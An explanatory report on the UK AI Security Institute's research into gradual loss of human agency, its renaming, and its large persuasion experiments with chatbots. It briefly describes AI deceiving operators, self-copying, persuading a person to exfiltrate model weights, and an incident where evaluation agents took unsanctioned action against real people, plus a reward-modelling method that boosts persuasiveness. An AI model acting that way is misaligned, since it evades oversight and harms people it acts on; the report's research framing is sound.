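# Societal resilience and human influence research at the UK AI Security Institute

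## The institute and the idea of gradual loss of human agency

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests leading AI systems, often before companies release them. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Besides its work on cyberattacks, weapons and the behaviour of AI systems themselves, AISI has two research streams about people and institutions. Human Influence covers how AI systems change what people believe, feel and do. Societal Resilience covers the risks of widespread use of advanced AI across the economy and society.

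Both streams relate to a worry that researchers call gradual disempowerment. On this view, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over work and judgement that now has to come from humans, even if no AI system ever seizes power. People would lose agency, or the ability to form their own views, make their own decisions and have those decisions shape what happens.

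### What the institute can and cannot do

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the institute at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out its remit the same month. AISI was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

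AISI's scope included effects on society from the start. The department named "societal impacts" as one of four areas for early tests. This area covered psychological effects, manipulation and persuasion, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. The department also suggested that AISI might develop ways to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", which comes close to describing the problem of gradual disempowerment.

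By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. AISI also reported that the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million by February 2026 with a coalition of partners. AISI was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though a later reorganisation of departments may have changed that. Governments in ten other countries have set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

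Cavanaugh and Camilleri also identify the main limit on AISI's powers, which is that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and so relies on developers' goodwill. That reliance became a public issue in autumn 2026. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had finished reviewing them. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

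Critics want the arrangement put into law. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Narayan defended the voluntary system the following month but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in UK regulation.

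The missing power matters for research on human agency because slow changes in behaviour would show up first in companies' records of how millions of people use their products day to day, and researchers cannot get those records without a company's help. Experiments on how a chatbot changes people's opinions are less affected, since they need volunteers and a chatbot, and researchers can often use one that is already on sale.

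### How people could lose influence without an AI takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by asking why large social systems give people roughly what they want. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control these systems by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other part is that the systems cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

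The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. People earn money because others need their work, and their spending steers what firms produce. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined its community therefore tended to disappear with it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

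Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence where earlier machines did not. A calculator took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do and what the result was for. AI systems can increasingly work out both. If they come to match or beat people across nearly all mental work, competition will push employers and governments to use them, even if nobody wants the overall result. A company that insists on human review of every decision will lose ground to one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in its administration and defence may fall behind its rivals.

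As the need for people falls, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike is little threat to an employer who can replace the workers. People without wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to produce what those people want. Some incentives already run against human interests, such as the rewards for holding people's attention with addictive content. AI systems could follow those incentives more efficiently than people do.

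Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the three systems might correct one another carry harmful influence just as well. The state can regulate the market and public opinion can restrain the state, but tobacco companies spent decades using money to shape both legislation and public attitudes. If most wealth came from AI, the owners of that wealth could use it to win rules and cultural attitudes that favoured more automation, and the wealth from that automation would buy them more influence.

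In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but their share of influence shrinks towards zero. Under "absolute disempowerment", the harsher outcome, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run activities outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards hold up, since humanity could no longer choose its own future.

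Kulveit and colleagues argue from concepts and historical analogy. They don't estimate how probable the outcome is or test any part of the argument on data. Their opening claims, about why institutions have served people so far, are fairly easy to accept. The later claims are harder to accept because they depend on AI being able to replace people in almost every role, owners and officials actually replacing them, and no institution holding out against it.

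### A state that lives less on wages

Suppose a country's treasury raises £80 of every £100 from wages and what wage earners spend, and £20 from company profits. If a mass protest halved the wage-based part for a year, the treasury would lose £40 of every £100. The government therefore has a strong financial reason, apart from elections, to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

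If AI systems took over most of the work and the proportions were reversed, the same protest would cost the treasury £10. Money spent on schools would no longer come back as tax on skilled work, while a threat by the few large AI operators to move abroad would put most of the budget at risk. Citizens would still have their votes but would have lost much of the leverage behind them.

Suppose the government then taxes AI profits and pays every household an income. Poverty falls, but the state no longer depends on households as it once did. They now depend on it for their living, and a later government could attach conditions to the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people use a system they still control to repair one they have lost, and so rely more on the system that remains. If citizens also learn about the payments mostly through AI systems run by the companies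 being taxed, culture becomes part of the same feedback loop and their votes become less independent.

No AI system in the story disobeys anyone. On the usual statistics the country does well, with output up and poverty down.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a real-world parallel with the "rentier state", a country whose government lives on oil revenue or similar income and so needs its citizens less. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. The parallel makes the mechanism plausible but does not establish how strong it is, because Kulveit and colleagues do not separate the effect of the revenue from that of other features that distinguish these countries.

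### The difference from AI systems that escape control

AISI usually means something narrower by loss of control. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described it as a risk that human overseers can no longer constrain an AI system's behaviour. On this definition, the danger comes from the system's actions. The department proposed testing AI systems for abilities that would make loss of control possible, such as deceiving operators, copying themselves and adapting to attempts to intervene.

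Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares sudden and gradual loss of control. In sudden loss, a single, very capable AI agent takes actions that lead fairly directly to disaster. Gradual loss involves many agents, and the harm comes from how they interact, without anyone intending it. Chin's pathway for gradual loss, based on Kulveit and colleagues, runs from generally capable AI through job losses to people who cannot afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy.

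Chin cites the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading algorithms erased almost $1 trillion in value within minutes, though the market had moved to algorithmic trading over years. Prices rebounded within half an hour, so the episode is better evidence of hidden dependence than of lasting loss.

The distinction matters in practice for an institute whose best-known tool is model testing. A test for deception can expose an AI system that works against its operators. In the gradual case, every system might pass, because the drift Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen while each system does exactly what its owner asked. Chin adds that developers can do little about this risk at the source, because it comes from the general usefulness that customers pay for. Most of the protection would have to come later, from how people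 introduce AI into workplaces and public services and how they support those who lose out. Societal Resilience is the AISI stream most closely related to these issues.

The two dangers partly overlap, since manipulation can contribute to both. An AI system may escape control by manipulating its overseers, or weaken human agency by manipulating voters or customers even while its owner fully controls it.

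### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that in both, all feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička then names several social mechanisms (recurring causal processes) that could slow, divert or reverse the slide.

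One is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a situation. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could change laws and investment long before AI has the feared effects. Another is organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did.

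The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would arrive everywhere at a similar pace, let alone become "global and permanent". Psychological reactions will differ too, as some people grow attached to AI companions and defend them while others feel that AI threatens their freedom and push back. Jedlička expects branching and often conflict-ridden futures, and uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

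The charge that Kulveit and colleagues treat humanity as passive goes too far. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they list ways to intervene, from taxes on AI revenue to new democratic procedures. Their stronger reply is that AI would weaken people's means of resistance if it did the work and staffed the security forces. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and uprisings may succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. Better surveillance could also let a state break up protests before they grew. Past revolts took place in societies that still needed the people who revolted, and even then, Jedlička grants, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

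Differences between countries offer less safety than they might seem to. If some states limit AI and grow more slowly as a result, people may end up with the least say in the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues give this as a reason why national measures would need international agreement.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. Jedlička also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they have often done so before.

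The critique substantially weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth, uniform and inevitable, but it weakens the underlying mechanism much less. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether people would react while institutions still need them or only afterwards. Neither side has data on this, which is a reason to ask what a public research body could measure.

### Five questions for a research programme

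Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect and measure the loss of human influence, and they suggest indicators for each system. This report interprets their suggestions as five questions to ask about any research programme in this field, though their paper does not present them as a list.

1. Does the research measure changes in individuals' beliefs and choices? Votes and purchases carry human preferences into larger systems only if people formed the preferences themselves. Kulveit and colleagues want evaluations of how strongly AI systems can influence people's emotions and how persuasively they write, along with figures on how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become.
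2. Does it measure the handing over of decisions? Possible indicators include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the money they spend without supervision, and their part in forming policy.
3. Does it measure a falling need for human participation? A worker may hand no decision to an AI system and still lose bargaining power because the employer no longer needs anyone in the job. Kulveit and colleagues propose counting AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking its role in courts and security forces.
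4. Does it trace feedback between the economy, culture and the state? Lobbying and financial regulation are useful places to look, because there one kind of power turns into another.
5. Does it show whether the change can be reversed? Kulveit and colleagues ask where the tipping points lie and which interventions work. A single measurement cannot answer that. Someone has to withdraw the AI or change the rules, and then see whether skills, jobs or influence come back.

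Some of these questions matter more to the argument than others. People worried about persuasion and propaganda long before AI, and a programme could study both well without addressing the argument's distinctive parts, which are the falling need for people, the feedback between systems and the difficulty of reversing the change.

Heavy use of AI also doesn't prove that people have lost agency. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to understand a benefits decision and then appeals against it has gained agency. Kulveit and colleagues list the distinction between helping people and displacing them as an open research problem.

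### Experiments and percentage points

Much of the evidence on beliefs and choices comes from randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as a conversation with a chatbot about a tax policy or one about an unrelated subject, and then measure the same outcome in both groups. Random assignment tends to balance age, politics and temperament between the groups, especially when the groups are large, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in the outcome to the condition. They often report results in percentage points. If 40% of the comparison group and 44% of the chatbot group support the policy, the difference is 4 percentage points, although support is 10% higher in relative terms. Researchers also use percentage points for attitudes measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average rises from 50 to 58, a change of 8 points, everyone could have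 shifted by 8 points, or one person in five could have shifted by 40 while the rest stayed the same.

A trial's results directly apply only to the people in it, the AI system they used and the period over which researchers followed them. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks for scoring AI systems, does not measure what happens to their users. Neither method is easy to apply to labour markets or parliaments, because nobody can randomly assign whole societies to different conditions and keep them apart. To study changes on that scale, researchers have to use surveys, usage records and economic statistics, which can show that two things changed together but seldom whether one caused the other.

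## What was dropped and kept when the institute was renamed

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. A government press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time.

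Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He listed the same security risks and the same excluded subjects. He wrote that his own department was dealing with the excluded subjects through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He gave no budget or timetable for either, and his description of them did not address freedom of speech.

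Kyle ended the letter by citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that danger could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He had been blunter in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic".

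AISI therefore kept loss of control, in its usual, narrower sense, after the renaming. The gradual loss of human agency has no obvious place in these statements, because every threat in them comes from a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system that escapes human control. Kyle wanted to protect citizens from people who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". If a ministry replaces its caseworkers with software to save money, citizens may end up with less influence over its decisions, even though the ministry is not using AI against anyone.

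### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that it had focused on security "from the start". In a written statement to both Houses on the day of his letter, Kyle implied that there was little to drop. He wrote that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

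The institute's earlier remit was broader than this suggests. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, said in 2023 that it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that AISI had also invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI systems for transport and emergency services. Bias may never have been central to AISI's work, but it was part of the remit until February 2025.

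Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the exclusion. He thought it could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society" unaddressed, and he could not tell whether the government planned to deal with them elsewhere. He also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In his letter, Kyle partly answered the question about a plan by naming two programmes, but he did not say whether either would test frontier AI systems, AISI's particular skill.

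The public arrangement that Kyle described to Onwurah no longer existed in that form after July 2026, when the government broke up his old department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and an enlarged culture department took over misinformation and online safety. The published summary of the changes does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance, though both may well have continued under another department.

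Bias, which researchers usually discuss as a matter of fairness, also affects people's agency. If a biased system wrongly refuses a family's benefit claim and no official can explain or reverse the refusal, the family loses both money and an effective way to contest the decision. By excluding bias, AISI gave up one practical way to study how the state treats citizens when software makes its decisions.

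AI Now, a US research institute that studies the social effects of AI, was concerned about the security of AI used in defence, and its statement did not mention bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and national security, where attackers could exploit the systems' weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the prospect that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

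The government had given her a reason to raise that point. When it announced the new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI was already testing, to explore the use of AI in public services. No evidence has emerged that the agreement affected a test, but a government that hopes to rely on a company's products has an interest in favourable test results, and AISI depends on the same company's goodwill for access to its models.

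Meyer made the boldest claim about the renaming, that AISI was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that escapes control. The claim about control was hard to reconcile with Kyle's speech in Munich. The claim about societal risks looked plausible in February, since the press release did not name any work on society that would continue, but it did not hold up for long. In March, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed "other potentially destabilising effects" alongside misuse and loss of control among the risks outpacing protective measures. Two months later, AISI published a research agenda with one stream on society and another on human influence.

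### Two problem statements in the research agenda

*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published on 6 May 2025, lists six risk domains. Four fit the new name easily: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, and "dual-use science", which concerns AI whose scientific skill could also help people make weapons. The other two are Societal Resilience and Human Influence.

Those two fit AISI's selection criteria less neatly. In one part of the agenda, AISI says it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. Later, it describes its chosen domains as those that could cause such harm *and* threaten national security. The difference may be careless drafting, but it matters here because a slow loss of influence by most of the population could count as severe and widespread harm, while being much harder to present as a threat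 to national security.

AISI opens its problem statement for Human Influence by arguing that as people hand over more decisions to AI systems, the systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them subtly. The systems could then "erode individual autonomy" and, on a large scale, manipulate whole groups and destabilise society.

AISI began its statement for Societal Resilience with the spread of advanced AI through communities and businesses, which it considered likely to cause "significant disruption to our societal institutions and social fabric". It added that it did not know how critical sectors were using AI, how fast they would adopt it, or how well UK society would cope.

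Human Influence concerns a system acting on a person, so researchers can compare people who talked to it with people who did not. The trouble studied under Societal Resilience may come from thousands of separate decisions to adopt AI, none of them harmful alone. AISI therefore planned to gather data on who was using AI and for what, and to add interviews, case studies and field observations. It called disruption "likely" but described the erosion of autonomy only as a potential result, even though it knew less about disruption. It was already running experiments on influence but had yet to find out how widely critical sectors used AI.

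Each statement contains part of the argument about gradual disempowerment. The Human Influence statement covers the relevant harm, lost autonomy, but attributes it to manipulation. The Societal Resilience statement covers the relevant cause, wide adoption, but the harm it describes is disruption. Kulveit and colleagues describe how wide adoption can lead to lost influence without manipulation or disruption. For example, a council might use AI to allocate housing and find that the service runs faster, makes fewer errors and keeps working through a staff shortage. The service would be resilient by most standards, but residents and councillors could have less say than before over who gets a home.

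AISI's plans for Societal Resilience come closer to addressing agency than its problem statement does. The stream was to focus on the sectors that most affect people's lives, especially where people meet AI in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to". For example, a patient can't opt out of the software a hospital uses to decide who is seen first. AISI also intended to model large-scale risks, including widespread overreliance (dependence on AI beyond what its reliability justifies), unstable markets or communications when many AI agents interact, harm from unreliable answers, the embedding of AI in critical infrastructure, and the mass circulation of AI-generated content. A further line of work, on the labour market, treats job changes as a threat to economic stability and does not mention workers' bargaining power.

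Delegation hardly appears in the plans for Human Influence, although the problem statement opens with it. AISI intended to study open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems, and "imperceptible influence", by which it meant subtle manipulation for commercial or political ends. These are all ways a system might affect its users, and studying them would not show how many decisions people have handed over or whether they could take them back.

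The agenda describes what AISI intended to do, and AISI called it a snapshot that could change. AISI also said that it could not publish all its methods and objectives because its work was sensitive, so a subject's absence from the agenda does not prove that AISI ignored it.

### How much of the societal work was new

At least part of the Societal Resilience work appears to have been new rather than kept, since AISI called it "a new research activity for 2025". AISI's agenda also described Human Influence mostly in the present tense, as a team that conducts experiments and surveys, but described Societal Resilience as a team that will track the use of AI and plans to design ways of collecting data.

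The institute kept its Human Influence research, which was under way before the renaming. In September 2024 AISI published a survey on whether people want AI to be more human-like, and the institute's blog now lists it under Human Influence. AISI may have added that label later, but the agenda also cites a survey on the same subject as part of the team's work.

Before AISI began its own Societal Resilience programme, it funded outside researchers to work on society's ability to cope with AI. In October 2024 it invited applications for Systemic Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each. It kept this commitment after the renaming and announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

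Bias was the topic most clearly dropped. Excluding freedom of speech had less visible effect, since AISI went on to study how chatbots inform voters and change political opinions. This work did not contradict Kyle, because measuring how a conversation changes someone's views does not require deciding what anyone may say.

In February 2025, Kyle said the work would not change, but the work on bias did narrow. Meyer reported that month that societal risks had been dropped, which was no longer accurate by May at the latest. AISI's in-house research on society appears to have grown in the months after the renaming. The renaming did not necessarily cause this growth, since the team may have been in preparation before Kyle went to Munich.

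### What AISI means by human influence

In her 2025 talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen, who works on the subject at AISI, gave a more exact definition of influence than the agenda does. She said that an AI system influences a person when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have.

AISI relies heavily on randomised controlled trials because of the word "otherwise". Researchers can't observe what a particular user would have believed without the conversation, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group.

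Gausen divided the ability to influence people into three capabilities:

- **Deception** is the ability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically.
- **Persuasion** is the ability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions.
- **Relationship-seeking** is the ability to produce responses that encourage users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions.

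In practice they often occur together. A system might lie to win someone over, or use what it has learned in a friendly conversation to choose a more effective argument.

Gausen also explained why tests of the AI system alone are not enough. Researchers can cheaply check whether a system refuses to manipulate people, or let it talk to a simulated user and look for persuasive arguments in its replies. They can also ask experts to provoke bad behaviour, or study records of real conversations. But whether an argument persuades someone depends on who they are, what they already thought, how long they have been talking to the system and where the conversation happens. Gausen therefore regards trials with human participants as the "gold standard", though they cost more and AISI cannot repeat them for every new model.

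The definition covers influence whether or not it is harmful. It includes a chatbot persuading a smoker to quit or correcting someone's false belief about vaccines. A measured effect is therefore not by itself evidence of lost agency. Researchers would also need to know whether the system gave accurate information, whether people realised it was trying to change their minds, and whether they would approve of the change on reflection.

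The definition also covers only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A worker whose employer replaces her with software has lost influence, yet no AI system has convinced her of anything. Slow cultural change is hard to fit in because once almost everyone gets news and advice through AI, few unaffected people are left to show what the population would otherwise have thought. The agenda's third category, imperceptible influence for commercial or political ends, is not listed separately among Gausen's three capabilities. It overlaps with deception, but a system can also steer people by choosing which true facts to mention first.

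Gausen's case for the research is partly about loss of control in the narrower sense. An AI system that wanted to escape its operators might need to persuade a person to help, for example by copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another computer. She called influence a "weak link" in such chains of events. Work on human influence is therefore useful even to a security institute that takes no interest in whether ordinary users think for themselves.

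AISI has also given a reason that centres on protecting those users. In *Research Assistant*, a job advert with a deadline of 1 June 2026, AISI said that its Human Influence team measures how frontier AI affects users in order to identify "risks to human agency and wellbeing" and develop ways to reduce them. The advert lists several research subjects that were not among Gausen's three capabilities, including advice-giving, sycophancy (a system's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy) and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human).

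An advert for a six-month junior post is modest evidence. It shows that the team was recruiting and how it described its purpose, but not that anyone at AISI had found a way to measure agency. The subjects it lists all concern interactions between a person and an AI system, and it does not mention companies or government departments replacing people with AI.

### Both streams through 2026

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed both streams among its research areas. It described Human Influence as the study of how AI systems could change people's views and "reduce individual autonomy", so the concern in the 2025 agenda had lasted at least a year. Societal Resilience covered how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

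AISI's blog, as of 17 November 2026, is a rough record of what the streams published. The table shows the main posts. AISI itself labelled all the Human Influence posts, but some posts are listed under Societal Resilience because of their subject.

| Date | Stream | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Human Influence | Whether people want human-like AI |
| April 2025 | Societal Resilience | Recipients of the Systemic Safety Grants |
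| Summer 2025 | Societal Resilience | The new team's approach |
| September 2025 | Human Influence | Chatbots as a source of information for voters |
| December 2025 | Human Influence | What makes conversational AI persuasive |
| March 2026 | Societal Resilience | What people use AI agents for |
| April 2026 | Human Influence | How a user's phrasing affects sycophancy |
| June 2026 | Human Influence | Whether AI systems admit to being AI |

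An entry dated 26 March 2026 in a separate research list on the AI Security Institute (AISI) website also carries the Societal Resilience label. In February 2026, AISI announced an agreement with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, to work on the security and social effects of voice systems. A partnership with Microsoft followed in May and included research on societal resilience.

The last post with a Human Influence label dates from 8 June. AISI published 18 other posts between then and the end of October. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is mainly about persuasion, relationships with AI or how society adopts it. Many concern cyberattacks, the security of AISI's own tests, and AI agents that act without permission. One reports an incident in which agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

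The five-month gap in posts does not show that the institute had closed either stream. A year passed between the first and second Human Influence posts in the table, and AISI described the team's studies in its agenda during that year. The blog is also an incomplete record of the research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at AISI and Oxford, came out a week after the June post and has no post of its own on the November list. Trials with thousands of participants take months to design, run and analyse, so work under way in the autumn might not appear until 2027.

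The shift in AISI's public output is easier to establish. In the second half of 2026 its blog was mostly about what AI systems can do and whether people can contain them, an understandable response to a year of serious incidents. This focus may also have left less attention for slower risks, but AISI has not published the staffing or funding figures for each stream needed to check this.

### Whether AISI names gradual disempowerment

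The phrase "gradual disempowerment" does not appear in any title or summary on AISI's blog list of November 2026, or in the agenda's chapters on risk. A web search also found no AISI page that uses it. These checks could miss a passing mention in a long technical paper, but AISI has probably not publicly adopted the term as the name of a research subject.

The phrase was still new when AISI wrote its agenda, since Kulveit and colleagues had published their paper earlier the same year. A government body might also prefer plainer words. More importantly, AISI describes only part of the same idea under other names. Its documents mention lost autonomy, overreliance and "risks to human agency", but not the two claims that turn these separate worries into a single hypothesis. The first is that institutions serve people partly because they need people. The second is that losses in the economy, culture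 and the state reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them.

In late November 2026, AISI's directors warned the prime minister about the direction of AI, writing about control in the narrower sense (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were especially worried about companies using AI to build their next models, and said that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

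A few weeks earlier, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had come closer to the gradual argument. He called Britain's reliance on foreign technology "a question of democratic power", as reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He argued that if the state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, the people it represents cannot control them either. Narayan was speaking for the government about dependence on other countries and their companies, but his reasoning has the same form as Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In both, voters can keep every formal right and still lose influence because the institution they elect has lost it first.

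## Experiments on political persuasion

AISI's main study of persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. In three experiments, 19 AI models tried to change people's minds on 707 British political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and the number of different individuals was 42,357. The team, from AISI and several universities, recruited UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

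The researchers wanted to know what makes AI persuasive, because the answer affects who could have persuasive AI. If persuasiveness came mostly from model size, the few companies with the largest models would gain most. If a cheap training method worked as well, almost anyone could build a persuasive system. The researchers also tested whether AI could win people over by tailoring its arguments to their personal data, as many people fear.

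### How the researchers measured a change of mind

Each participant saw one policy, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. Participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how far they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score, so that a high number always meant approval, and averaged the three scores.

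Participants then had a text conversation with an AI model instructed to persuade them to support the policy. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, and afterwards they answered the same three questions again.

Most people in the control group also chatted with an AI model, but about a harmless subject such as cats, printed books or working from home. In the first experiment, a fifth of the control group read a short non-political text instead. The researchers needed a control group because people may give a different answer the second time just because they have thought about the question. They calculated the effect of persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for people's initial ratings.

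That effect averaged 9.4 points across all the versions of AI they tested. Suppose a participant starts the net-zero questions with 40 for support, 60 for "bad idea" and 40 for good consequences. Her second answer becomes 40 when reversed, so her score is 40. After the conversation she answers 51, 49 and 51, which raises her score to 51 and moves her from mild opposition to roughly neutral. If similar people in the control group drifted from 40 to 41.6 without hearing any argument, then 1.6 of her 11 points probably didn't come from persuasion, and the remaining 9.4 are the effect.

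A shift of that size moves only some people from opposing a policy to supporting it. Someone who started at 20 would end near 29 and still oppose the policy. If starting scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everybody moved by 9.4 points, about nine in every hundred people would switch from opposition to support. In practice, participants who disagreed at the start moved more, by 15.2 points on average.

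A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their views remained.

Conversations also persuaded people more than a 200-word argument by the same model, moving them 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. A study by Argyle and others, published earlier in 2025, found no clear advantage for conversation, but the AISI study is far larger and deserves more weight on this point.

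### Size, training, prompts and personal data

Developers usually train larger models differently from smaller ones. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten freely available models from the Llama and Qwen families the same training in ordinary conversation. They measured size by the computation used to train each model. Every tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion among these ten models and 1.6 points across all the models in the study. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

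The researchers then studied post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. In one method, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference. In the other, they trained a second AI system on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's view. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the best predicted result.

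This second method, called reward modelling, added 2.3 points to the freely available models' average effect of 7.3 points. It worked especially well on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in their July 2025 preprint that it raised this model's effect from roughly 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so large companies' restrictions on their own products would not stop a determined propagandist.

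OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart. The researchers assumed they were the same size but had different post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the study's trend implies that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add only 3.2 points. AISI's article for general readers, *How do AI models persuade?*, lists as its first finding that post-training matters more than model scale.

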